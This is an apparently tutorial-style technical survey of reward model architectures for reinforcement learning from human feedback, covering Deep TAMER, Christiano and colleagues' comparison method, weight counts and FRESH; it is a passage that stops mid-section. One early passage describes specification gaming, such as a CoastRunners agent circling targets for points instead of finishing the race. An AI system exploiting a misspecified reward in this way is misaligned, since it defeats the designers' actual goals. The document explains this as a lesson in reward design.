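# Architectures for reward models learned from human feedback in deep reinforcement learning

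## Learning a reward from human judgements

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. Engineers use reward models in reinforcement learning, where a program such as a game player, a simulated robot or a language model improves by trial and error, when they cannot write down a satisfactory formula for success. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network also chooses the program's behaviour, so a typical system contains at least two networks, one to choose behaviour and one to score it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "reinforcement learning from human feedback" for any method in which human feedback defines what the program should aim for.

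### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An *agent* acts in an environment over a series of time steps. For example, a cleaning robot might work on a three-by-three grid of squares, with its charging dock in the top right corner. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the robot's square. An *action* is a choice available to the agent, such as moving one square up, down, left or right. The *observation* is what the agent's sensors detect, which may not capture the whole state. If the robot has only a camera pointing at the floor, several squares may look the same. Similarly, a single image from a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

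After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Suppose the robot gets 10 for reaching the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for any other move. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the top left corner and goes straight to the dock collects rewards of 0 and then 10, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it takes four moves instead, the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

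A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and reinforcement learning is a search for a policy with a high expected return. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. If the policy is to take a shortest route to the dock, the top left corner has a value of 9. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. In the top left corner, moving right has a Q-value of 9, while moving down has a Q-value of 7.29 because it leaves the robot three moves from the dock.

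Both moves earn the same immediate reward, 0, and differ only in their Q-values. A person watching the robot would probably approve of the move to the right and disapprove of the other, but it is not obvious whether this approval is a reward or something closer to a Q-value. The ambiguity matters a good deal for how to build and use a reward network.

### Why the reward may have to be learned

One line of code can specify the reward for nine squares and a dock, but harder tasks need more design. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker, a standard test problem, whose hand-written reward combines a bonus for staying up, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Somebody had to choose those terms and their weights. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and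 Taylor, 2026), practitioners often keep adjusting the formula until the agent behaves acceptably.

Even experts get this wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts design rewards and found that they tended to judge each state-action pair on its own, whereas the learning algorithm maximises the total reward. For example, if the cleaning robot earned 1 point for every move that brought it closer to the dock, instead of 10 points at the dock, each reward would look sensible. But going straight to the dock from the top left corner would return 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while stepping towards the dock and back again forever would return about 5.3, so the best policy would never dock.

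The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but its agent instead went round in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) attributes this sort of behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That seems right, because a better algorithm would only have circled more efficiently.

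Other tasks have no plausible reward formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings. People can still recognise a clean table. A person could instead demonstrate the task, but only if they can perform it, and few people can show a machine with many joints and a non-human body how to move. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips using 900 human judgements, collected in less than an hour.

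A person can't practically assign every reward directly, because deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest.

A reward model learns both the standards and the mistakes of the people who train it. In the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts who chose between pairs of behaviours contradicted the task's built-in reward 12.8% of the time, and the study counts these choices as mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports disagreement that looks less like error. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, and most preferred the lower-scoring clip when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy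 or indirect, even though they could see both scores. The sample is small, but a label alone does not show whether someone made a mistake or disagreed with the built-in reward, and the reward model has to fit both.

### The feedback loop

Most systems of this kind repeat four steps.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system records what happens.
2. A person judges some of the recorded behaviour.
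3. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the judgements collected so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's predictions as if the environment had supplied them.

In Christiano and colleagues' version, these steps run in parallel, so the agent never waits for the person. The person sees clips of one or two seconds and needs three to five seconds for each judgement, so a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 judgements performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. Results varied widely even with 5,500 human judgements per game, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level.

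Judgements need to be collected throughout training, because an improving policy carries the agent into situations that nobody has judged yet. Christiano and colleagues tested the alternative by collecting all the judgements at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal. Kharyal and colleagues call feedback that arrives during training *online* and feedback from a fixed, pre-collected dataset *offline*. Offline feedback is convenient, but it risks the same failure when the dataset is narrow.

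*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) builds on an earlier method called TAMER and uses a shorter feedback loop, in which a person watches the agent live and reacts as it plays. A network predicts the feedback each available action would receive, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The method has no separate policy network and does not sum future rewards. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari Bowling, giving on the order of 1,000 signals per session, and six of them ended with an agent that bowled better than they did.

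### Scores and comparisons

These two systems also use different kinds of feedback. Deep TAMER uses *scores*, which are numbers a person assigns to the agent's recent behaviour. Scores can also be grades, as in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), where people watched one stretch of behaviour at a time and rated it without comparing it to another. Christiano and colleagues use *comparisons*, in which a person watches two clips and picks the better one, declares a tie, or declines to compare them. If the person declines, the system discards the pair.

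Kharyal and colleagues point out that a plain choice between two clips carries one bit of information. It does not record how much better the chosen clip was, or whether either clip was good. If the cleaning robot spins on the spot in both clips, a person comparing them can at most call them equal, whereas grading each clip "bad" would record that both were poor.

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. White and colleagues' participants, however, reported less mental effort when rating than when comparing. The two findings are compatible because effort and consistency are different, and choosing among a few grades is easier than picking a number on an open scale.

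Christiano and colleagues removed human inconsistency from one experiment by replacing the person with a program that knew the true reward. They trained the reward model either on the true total for each clip or on comparisons derived from those totals. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks. They suggest this was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. The choice between scores and comparisons therefore affects the result even when the judge never errs, so if an experiment changes both the kind of judgement and the network, we cannot attribute the difference to the network.

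People can give feedback in other ways, such as correcting the agent or demonstrating the task, but for training a network these mostly reduce to the same two kinds. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses six types. It treats two of them, ratings and descriptions, as numbers for the network to match, and turns the other four into choices between two pieces of behaviour. For instance, a demonstration counts as preferable to random movement.

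### Inside the network

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, carried out in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list on. Without the fixed function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums.

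The early layers usually form an *encoder*, which turns raw input into a short list of features. The encoder in Deep TAMER reduces the two latest screen images from the bowling game, 51,200 numbers, to 100 features. Warnell and colleagues set its 76,035 weights before any person gave feedback, by training it together with a second network that learned to rebuild the images from the 100 features. A *head* is a final group of layers that turns the features into one kind of output, such as a predicted score. Several heads can share one encoder.

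Training reduces the *loss*, a number that grows as the network's predictions move further from the human judgements. For example, a network with one weight, w, might predict a score by multiplying its input by w. If the input is 2 and w is 1, the network predicts 2. If the person gave a score of 3 and the loss is the square of the gap, the loss is 1. The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Here it is −4, so raising w slightly will lower the loss. A *gradient step* moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. Raising w by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, to 1.2, changes the prediction to 2.4 and cuts the loss to 0.36. Training repeats this many thousands of times over all the weights that are free to change.

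Changing a weight that contributes to many predictions changes all of them. This lets the network generalise from a few judgements to situations that nobody has judged, but it also means that a judgement about one action can distort the prediction for another. The network's architecture determines which predictions share weights.

A person's approval of the robot's move to the right from the top left corner could be used to train several kinds of network. One might have four outputs, one for each direction, and training would adjust the output for "right". Another might take the direction as part of its input and give a single number. A third might ignore the direction and score only what the robot's camera shows. All three can fit this judgement perfectly, but they may still give different predictions for moving right from the square below, or for moving down from the corner. Deep TAMER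 and Christiano and colleagues' system differ in the shape of their networks, but also in the kind of judgement, the tasks and the way the agent uses the predictions. A designer of a reward network therefore cannot work out from their results what difference the network's shape makes when the judgements are the same.

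## What a reward network takes in and what it gives out

The networks that could learn from a person's approval of the robot's move differ in their inputs and in how many numbers they output. Here, s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and r is the network's prediction.

- An *observation-only network*, r(s), reads what the agent observes and gives one number.
- A *per-action-output network*, r(s,·), reads the state and gives one number for each available action. The dot stands for all the actions at once.
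- An *action-input network*, r(s,a), reads the state and one action together and gives one number.
- An action-input network can also read the next state, in which case its prediction is r(s,a,s′).

For the robot in the top left corner, a per-action-output network might return 1 for right, −0.5 for down and −1 for each of the two moves into a wall. An action-input network could give the same four numbers, but only one at a time.

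A reward network that takes in only the observation gives the same score whatever the agent does next, but it can still be used to train an agent. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses such a network to predict the reward that follows each observation. Actions still matter because they lead to different observations with different scores, and a reinforcement learning algorithm takes those later scores into account. Deep TAMER's method of choosing the action with the highest prediction would not work here, because every action would tie.

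In practice, s is usually an observation rather than the full state. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward network a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel screen images so that it could detect movement. They also blacked out the on-screen score, because the network could otherwise have predicted the reward from it without learning anything about the game.

Taking the next state as input helps when the same action can have different results. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one move in five, leaving it where it was, and a person scores a completed move 1 and a slip 0. An r(s,a) network must give a single score to "right, from the corner", and the score that minimizes squared error is the average, 0.8. An r(s,a,s′) network can give 1 to the completed move and 0 to the slip. In a deterministic environment, s′ follows from s and a, so it adds no information, but including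 it means the network doesn't have to work out the action's consequences. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that people judge outcomes rather than pairs of states and actions, in which case they are often judging the next state.

A network can also read both states and skip the action. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, trained one on demonstrations, with the form

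f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g and h are smaller networks and γ is the discount factor. In the return for a whole run, each γh(s′) cancels against the −h(s) of the next step, and only the first and last h terms survive. The h network can therefore shift reward earlier or later in a run without much changing the total.

The imitation library, which is used to learn rewards from demonstrations or comparisons, has a basic reward network with separate settings for including the state, the action, the next state and a flag that marks the end of a run as inputs. By default, it takes only the state and the action. According to imitation's *Reward Networks* page, a network must return one reward per step. A network with one output per action would meet this requirement only if it first selected the output for the action taken.

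### How an action enters the network

A network's inputs are numbers, so an action such as "right" has to be encoded numerically. The usual choice is a *one-hot code*, a list with one place per action that holds a 1 for the encoded action and 0 everywhere else. With the order up, down, left, right, the code for "right" is (0, 0, 0, 1). The designer appends this list to the state features. Numbering the four directions from 1 to 4 would be a poor choice, because direction 4 would then contribute four times as much to a weighted sum as direction 1.

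In the first layer, each place in the code has its own weights. Since all but one of the places hold 0, the code adds one fixed list of numbers to the layer's sums, with a different list for each action. A *learned embedding* makes this choice of list explicit by using a table that holds a short list of adjustable numbers for each action. The network looks up the action's list and processes it like any other input.

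Images need an extra step, because the layers that process them take a grid as input. An image consists of one or more *channels*, which are grids of the same height and width, such as the red, green and blue parts of a photograph. Peschl and colleagues also trained a reward network on comparisons, for agents in small grid worlds where each kind of object had its own channel. They turned the one-hot action into an embedding as large as the entire state, reshaped it into extra channels and stacked these on the originals, which doubled the number of channels. On their 16-by-16 grid with nine actions, the embedding needs 9 × 256 = 2,304 weights for each kind of object. That is more than the total for the small network worked through below, so the choice of encoding can affect size more than the choice of design.

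A *continuous* action, such as the force to apply at each joint of a simulated walker, is a list of numbers. PrefPPO and PEBBLE, two methods that learn from comparisons, append this list to the state. Metcalf and colleagues passed the state and the action through separate layers before joining the results, because their method trains the joined features to predict the features of the next state, which requires encoding a state without an action. On one walking task, this change increased the number of weights by only about 0.007%.

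### Counting the weights

Deep TAMER passes 100 features through two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 16 units each, and its bowling game has four actions: do nothing, up, down and bowl. Each unit has one weight per input and a *bias*, an adjustable constant that it adds to the weighted sum of its inputs.

With one output per action, the count is:

- first hidden layer: 100 × 16 + 16 = 1,616
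- second hidden layer: 16 × 16 + 16 = 272
- output layer: 16 × 4 + 4 = 68

The total is 1,956. With a one-hot action as input, the first layer reads 104 numbers and the output layer has a single unit:

- first hidden layer: 104 × 16 + 16 = 1,680
- second hidden layer: 272
- output layer: 16 + 1 = 17

This comes to 1,969, a difference of 13. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in the table. The last row assumes that the next state also has 100 features.

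| Design | Numbers read (4 actions) | Numbers given (4 actions) | Weights and biases, 4 actions | Weights and biases, 18 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(s) | 100 | 1 | 1,905 | 1,905 |
| r(s,·) | 100 | 4 | 1,956 | 2,194 |
| r(s,a) | 104 | 1 | 1,969 | 2,193 |
| r(s,a,s′) | 204 | 1 | 3,569 | 3,793 |

Each further action adds 17 parameters to a per-action-output network and 16 to an action-input network, so the two designs grow at nearly the same rate. They are exactly the same size at 17 actions. At 18, the number of joystick actions that *Learning to Play* (2026) gives for Atari games, the difference is negligible compared with the tens of thousands of weights in Deep TAMER's encoder. Size therefore would not explain why one design learned faster than the other. The designs differ in where they place each action's own weights. A per-action-output network has them at the end, after the state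 has passed through layers that all actions share, while an action-input network has them at the start and shares everything after them.

### Finding the best action

A network with one output per action scores every action in one pass, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. A network that takes the action as an input has to run once for each action, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) notes this drawback in earlier networks and therefore gives its Q-network (a network that predicts Q-values) one output per action.

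The extra computation depends on where the action enters. In the worked example, the per-action-output network needs 1,600 + 256 + 64 = 1,920 multiplications to score four actions, while four complete passes through the action-input network need 7,744. Most of the work in those passes is repeated because the state is the same each time. A program can instead do the first layer's 1,600 multiplications for the state once and reuse the result. For each action, it then adds that action's list of 16 numbers and runs only the remaining layers, which take 272 multiplications. This reduces the total to 1,600 + 4 × 272 = 2,688. For 18 actions, the figures are 2,144 for the per-action-output network, 38,880 for complete passes and 6,496 for passes that reuse the state calculation.

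The encoder usually takes the most computation. If the action enters after the encoder, the encoder runs only once to compare several actions in the same state. In Peschl and colleagues' network, the action enters as image channels before the first layer, so comparing nine actions would take nine full passes. They didn't need to make this comparison, because a separate policy network chose the actions and the reward network scored only those the agent had taken.

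Q-learning, the method Mnih and colleagues used, needs the highest Q-value over all actions to choose a move and to compute its training targets. Most reward networks, with the exception of Deep TAMER, score completed steps and need one pass per step under any of the designs, which weakens the case for copying the Q-network's shape.

### Why a linear network needs separate weights for each action

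The designs differ most sharply when there are no hidden layers. Write w·s for the sum of the state features, each multiplied by its weight. If the network reads the state and a one-hot action, its prediction is

r(s,a) = w·s + b_a

where b_a is the weight on action a's place in the code. To compare two actions in the same state, subtract one prediction from the other. The term w·s cancels, leaving b_a − b_a′, where a′ is the other action. The state has dropped out, so whichever action has the largest b is best in every state. More training data cannot change that.

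With one output per action, each action has its own list of weights:

r(s,a) = w_a·s + b_a

Now the difference is (w_a − w_a′)·s + b_a − b_a′, which depends on the state, so the best action can vary.

Suppose the cleaning robot is x columns and y rows from the dock. In the top left corner, x = 2 and y = 0, and the robot should move right. In the bottom right corner, x = 0 and y = 2, and it should move up. With separate weights for each action, the network can predict x for "right" and y for "up", which gives the correct move in both corners. A linear network with the action as input has to score the same move higher in both. If that move is "right", the robot in the bottom right corner drives into the wall.

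The linear version of TAMER that Warnell and colleagues used for comparison had separate weights for each action, so it did not have this problem. Better features can also fix the problem in the linear action-input network. Kaufmann and colleagues write the general linear reward as ψ·φ(s,a), where φ turns a state and an action into a list of features and ψ holds the weights. If φ includes the product of every state feature with every entry in the one-hot code, the action-input network becomes identical to the one with separate weights. But, as they point out, someone has to know in advance which features are good. Most recent reward models use non-linear networks instead.

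Hidden layers remove the limit because they let the action change how the network treats the state. Two hidden units are enough for the robot. Let "right" and "up" stand for the corresponding places in the one-hot code, each 0 or 1:

r = max(0, x + 2·right − 2) + max(0, y + 2·up − 2)

When the action is "right", the first unit gives x and the second gives max(0, y − 2), which is 0 because y is never more than 2. When the action is "up", the first unit gives 0 and the second gives y. The action works as a gate that selects which state feature gets through, and the predictions match those of the network with separate weights.

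A network with one output per action has the separation between actions built in. A network that takes the action as an input has to learn that separation during training, and a few hundred judgements may not be enough, even if the network can represent the gate required.

Per-action outputs are also limited, though less severely, because each is a linear function of the same 16 numbers from the last hidden layer. An action-input network can compute a different 16 numbers for each action. This difference hardly matters with four actions, but it would matter more with 10,000.

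### Continuous actions

No network can have a separate output for every possible force at a joint. A designer can divide the range into steps, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and six joints with five levels of force each make 5⁶ = 15,625 actions. Action-input networks accept continuous actions without any change, and observation-only networks don't take actions as input. Finding the best action is still difficult because nobody can run a network on infinitely many candidates, so a separate policy network usually chooses the action.

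Some tasks combine discrete and continuous actions. In the test game Platform, the agent chooses whether to run, hop or leap, and also chooses a distance. An earlier Q-network, P-DQN, had one output for each of the three moves and took all three distances as inputs. In *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Parameterised Action Spaces*, Bester, James and Konidaris (2019) found that changing the distance for "leap" also changed the predictions for "run" and "hop", even though that distance has no effect on those moves. Early in training, this could make the agent choose a worse move.

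To fix this, they ran the network once per move, with the other moves' distances set to zero, and kept only that move's output. The passes can run in parallel as a single batch. Giving each move its own network would also have separated the distances, but it would have multiplied the number of weights. The multi-pass version learned from less data than P-DQN and ended with better policies on Platform and two robot-soccer tasks. Both versions had the same network structure and, as far as Bester and colleagues describe, the same training settings, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of how the action enters the network. However, the result is for Q-networks, and a reward network trained on human judgements might not gain as much.

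### Thousands of actions, or a changing set

With 10,000 actions, the small per-action-output network would grow from 1,956 weights and biases to 171,888. A network with a larger encoder grows by a smaller factor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for an Atari Q-network with about 1.68 million weights and biases before the output layer, plus 513 for each action, so 10,000 actions would roughly quadruple its size. Moving the action to the input as a one-hot code helps little, because the small network would still need 161,905 weights and biases.

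A shortage of data is likely to be a problem before a shortage of memory. A thousand judgements cannot cover 10,000 actions even once, and under either scheme each action has weights of its own that are not adjusted until someone judges that action.

Describing actions by their properties keeps the network the same size however many actions there are. If 20 numbers describe any action, the small action-input network needs 120 × 16 + 16 + 272 + 17 = 2,225 weights and biases. Reward models for language models take this idea further, because the action can be an entire written response and there are far too many possible responses to list. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the common design as a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a head that outputs a single score.

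Descriptions also help when the set of actions changes. If an engineer gives the cleaning robot a diagonal move, a per-action-output network needs a fifth output, with 17 new untrained numbers, and a network with one-hot input needs a fifth place in the code, with 16. Neither network has any basis for scoring the new move until somebody judges it. If the code instead describes each move by its horizontal and vertical distance, "right" is (1, 0), "up" is (0, 1) and the diagonal move is (1, 1). The network can then score the diagonal move before anyone judges it, using what it has learned about the other two, though the score may be wrong, particularly if the robot handles diagonals badly. Removing an action is easy under every design, because the agent can ignore its score.

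### Actions that leave no visible trace

In the top left corner, the robot can drive into the wall above it or the wall to its left. Either way it stays where it is, and its floor-facing camera shows the same picture. If the owner minds damage to one wall but not the other, r(s) cannot express the difference, and neither can a network that takes both s and s′. The network must either take the action as an input or have a separate output for each action.

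Penalties for effort raise the same problem in robotics. A walker might hold the same pose with its joints relaxed or straining against each other, and a picture of the pose does not show the forces that the penalty depends on. Many actions do affect later observations, however. In the bowling game, after the ball is released, the next few images show it rolling down the lane, and an observation-only network can score those images.

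The learned reward also depends on what the person saw. Someone who watches a video of the walker cannot see the strain either, so they will not penalise it. Adding the action to the input then gives the network information about the forces, but no labels that would train it to penalise the strain.

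## One output per action, trained from scores

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method in which a person trains an agent by watching it and signalling approval or disapproval. Deep TAMER replaces TAMER's linear model with a neural network that has one output per action, but most of the reasoning behind it comes from the original.

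### The original TAMER

Like Deep TAMER, a TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that predicting feedback is much easier than ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that learns only from the result of a game has to work out which of its many moves led to the win or loss. A trainer who understands the game has already thought about where a move leads, so the agent can treat the feedback as a label on what it has just done. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) therefore describes a score as roughly a Q-value under the policy the trainer has in mind.

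Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* lists the changes that turn a standard reinforcement learning program into a TAMER agent. The engineer sets the discount factor to 0, so later rewards are ignored, and replaces the reward with the human trainer's signal. When no signal arrives, the program does not update the model, because the trainer may just be satisfied or looking away.

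Reinforcement learning agents usually try some actions at random, in case one turns out better than expected. TAMER often doesn't need to. Suppose the cleaning robot in the top left corner predicts 0.2 for "down" and 0 for "right". It moves down, and the trainer disapproves. Once the prediction for "down" falls below 0, the robot tries moving right. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are bad. But if the robot is doing something acceptable and the trainer doesn't know of a better option, the robot will never find it.

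In the first experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. An action was a final resting place for the current piece, so the number of actions varied from piece to piece, and a fixed set of outputs would have been awkward. Knox and Stone instead used a single list of weights over features that described how a placement would change the board. This is a linear action-input model, but it avoids the problem of the one-hot code because the features already combine the state and the action.

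The agents cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game, when the four automatic methods in Knox and Stone's comparison table had cleared five or fewer. Three of those methods did far better in the long run, and one cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games.

### Deep TAMER's network

A screen image, unlike a Tetris board, is hard to summarise by hand, so Deep TAMER gets its 100 features from the encoder. Warnell and colleagues trained the encoder on images from random play and then froze it. Human feedback therefore trains only the 1,956 weights and biases in the two hidden layers and the four outputs, about 2.5% of the network's 77,991 parameters.

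The encoder was trained to reconstruct images, a slightly different task from judging bowling. Omitting a ball that covers only a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction error, even if the trainer is watching nothing else, so an encoder can reconstruct images well without encoding the ball. Because the encoder is then frozen, training on feedback cannot correct such an omission.

When the agent bowls and the trainer gives a score of 1, training compares that score with the "bowl" output only. The other three outputs have no target, because nobody knows what score the trainer would have given those actions. Their predictions still change, because all four actions share 1,888 weights and biases, and each has only 17 of its own.

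A small network with one hidden unit shows the effect. The hidden unit multiplies the input by a shared weight of 1. The "bowl" output multiplies the result by 0.5 and the "up" output multiplies it by 0.4, so an input of 1 gives predictions of 0.5 and 0.4. The trainer then gives "bowl" a score of 1. With squared error as the loss, a gradient step of size 0.1 raises the "bowl" weight to 0.6 and the shared weight to 1.05, and leaves the "up" weight at 0.4. The prediction for "bowl" rises to 0.63, but the prediction for "up" also rises, to 0.42, although the trainer has not scored "up".

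### Spreading a score over recent actions

Warnell and colleagues ran the game at about 20 steps a second, and nobody can see and judge a move in a twentieth of a second. Deep TAMER therefore applies each score to all the steps from 0.2 to 4 seconds before it. For a score h, the loss on one of those steps is

loss = w × (prediction − h)²

where w is the assumed probability that the person meant that step. Deep TAMER treats every delay in the range as equally likely, which spreads the probability evenly over 3.8 seconds. At 20 steps a second, that is 3.8 × 20 = 76 steps, each with a weight of 1/76. One press of a key gives the network 76 examples to learn from, all with the same target.

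Signals arrived about once every 25 steps, so the windows overlapped and each step fell within about three of them. Suppose the three scores are 1, 1 and −1. Their weights are equal, so the prediction with the lowest total loss is their average, 1/3.

Most of these labels are wrong because the trainer probably had one throw in mind, not the 75 steps around it. Averaging corrects some of the errors. If moving up comes before good and bad throws equally often, its scores tend to cancel, whereas releasing the ball from a good position comes before praise more often than blame. However, averaging requires many signals and cannot separate two actions that always occur together.

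The original TAMER instead compares the score with the weighted sum of the predictions in the window. Suppose two steps have equal weights, their predictions are 1.5 and 0.5, and the score is 1. TAMER's sum is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which equals the score, so the predictions stay the same. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the score separately, so it lowers the first and raises the second until both are 1.

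Warnell and colleagues suspect that Deep TAMER's loss better reflects what trainers mean, since people judge individual actions, but this is not obvious. If the trainer had a single throw in mind, TAMER's loss can assign most of the credit to that throw, whereas Deep TAMER's loss pulls every action in the window towards the same score. The published results can't settle this, because nobody has tested both losses on the same network.

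They compared two assumptions about the delay, using the same network. Eight people trained agents with a gamma distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, which puts most of its weight on delays of under a second. The even spread produced better agents, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell and so responded between 2 and 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The even spread puts 2/3.8, or 53%, of its weight on that range. The gamma distribution puts around 1% there, so it assigned nearly all the credit to steps when the ball was already rolling.

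The right window depends on the task. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people train agents on bowling and two maze games. When they tested a version of Deep TAMER, they kept its window of 0.2 to 4 seconds for bowling but shortened it to 0.2 to 1 second for the mazes. An engineer who copies Deep TAMER's network to a new task without checking how quickly people respond could easily blame the network for problems caused by a badly chosen window.

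### Learning from the same feedback many times

TAMER learns from each signal once and then discards it. Deep TAMER stores all signals, along with the steps in their windows, in a *replay buffer* and reuses them throughout training. It updates the network whenever the trainer gives feedback, so that the trainer sees a response, and also every 10 steps, using a random sample from the buffer. A 15-minute session has 18,000 steps, or about 720 signals at one per 25 steps. The buffer adds 1,800 updates to the 720 that the signals trigger directly, so the network gets about three and a half times as many updates from the same feedback.

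The drawback is that old feedback may be out of date. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, and in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) they recommended giving recent examples more weight. Deep TAMER's buffer keeps all feedback, so if a clumsy throw earned praise in the second minute and criticism in the twelfth, the network learns a score in between.

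There is some evidence that trainers' standards drift. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the feedback from Zhang and colleagues' 50 trainers and found that nearly identical moments, at least 100 steps apart, often received very different scores. The pattern was clear in the maze games and weaker in bowling, where sessions were shorter and the screen changes less. Ji and Chen then trained reward models only on which of two scores was higher, using pairs given within the same five seconds. With feedback from the 15 trainers who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, agents trained this way outperformed those whose reward model was fitted directly to the scores. With feedback from all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse in one of the mazes. Comparing nearby scores helps when standards drift, but it doesn't correct feedback that was poor from the start.

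### The bowling experiment

Warnell and colleagues had nine people train Bowling agents with the original TAMER, for comparison with the nine Deep TAMER sessions. Each trainer played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes before the 15-minute session with a fresh agent. The TAMER agents learned nothing useful. On average, the Deep TAMER agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional games tester's score by the end.

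Warnell and colleagues also ran two algorithms that learn from the game's score without human help. Double DQN trains a Q-network, and A3C trains a policy and a value network on many copies of the game at once. Neither learned to play in 15 minutes. Published scores for such methods ranged from 35 to 70, out of a possible 270, even after 50 to 100 million training steps.

This comparison shows how much a person's knowledge helps, but it provides very little evidence about the network. The game awards points rarely and late, while a trainer can judge each throw as it happens. An agent with the same trainer and a different reward network might have beaten Double DQN just as easily.

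The comparison with TAMER comes closer to testing architecture, but the network, the loss and the replay buffer all changed together. The output design stayed the same, because Warnell and colleagues gave their TAMER agent separate weights for each action. So the result is not evidence for or against having one output per action.

It isn't clear that the hidden layers made the difference. Warnell and colleagues suggest that TAMER failed because a linear model cannot handle pixels. A linear model that reads 51,200 pixels for each of four actions has 204,800 weights to learn from about 1,000 signals, whereas Deep TAMER had 1,956. They did not test a linear model on the 100 encoded features, which would have needed only 404 weights and biases. If that model had learned to bowl, the encoder would explain the improvement. Warnell and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game and that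 they chose their settings by intuition, apart from the delay weighting, because a search would have required too much human feedback.

Zhang and colleagues' later results suggest that Deep TAMER has trouble with longer tasks. Their games had continuous actions, so an agent could not compare a separate output for each action. They rebuilt Deep TAMER with one network that takes an action as input and predicts the feedback, and a second that chooses actions likely to score well. In their simplified bowling game, where one action set up an entire roll and the reward arrived straight afterwards, every method did about equally well, including reinforcement learning with no human feedback. In the mazes, their own method, GUIDE, reached success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than the rebuilt Deep TAMER. But GUIDE also added the task's own reward to the human feedback, took future rewards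 into account and let trainers give a continuous signal by moving a mouse. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and none involves the number of network outputs.

### FRESH: the probability of being the best action

TAMER and Deep TAMER do not use the game's score. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes both as methods that replace the task's reward. Discarding that reward is a waste when one exists. Knox and Stone pointed out in 2010 that human feedback is informative but contains mistakes, while the task's reward is correct by definition but carries little information. They tried eight ways of combining the two on a simple driving task, and several beat both TAMER and reinforcement learning alone.

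*FRESH* (Feedback-based REward SHaping; Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) applied one of these combinations, a bonus added to the reward, to games with image input. The system replayed recorded games, slowly if necessary, and the trainer marked individual actions as good or bad, said "cannot tell", or skipped the rest of a recording. Because each label belongs to a known step, FRESH does not need delay weights.

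The network again has one output per action, but the outputs mean something different. Each is the probability that the action is the best one in that state, and together they add up to 1. If the network gives action a the probability p, the loss is

- −log p when the trainer marks a as good
- −log(1 − p) when the trainer marks a as bad

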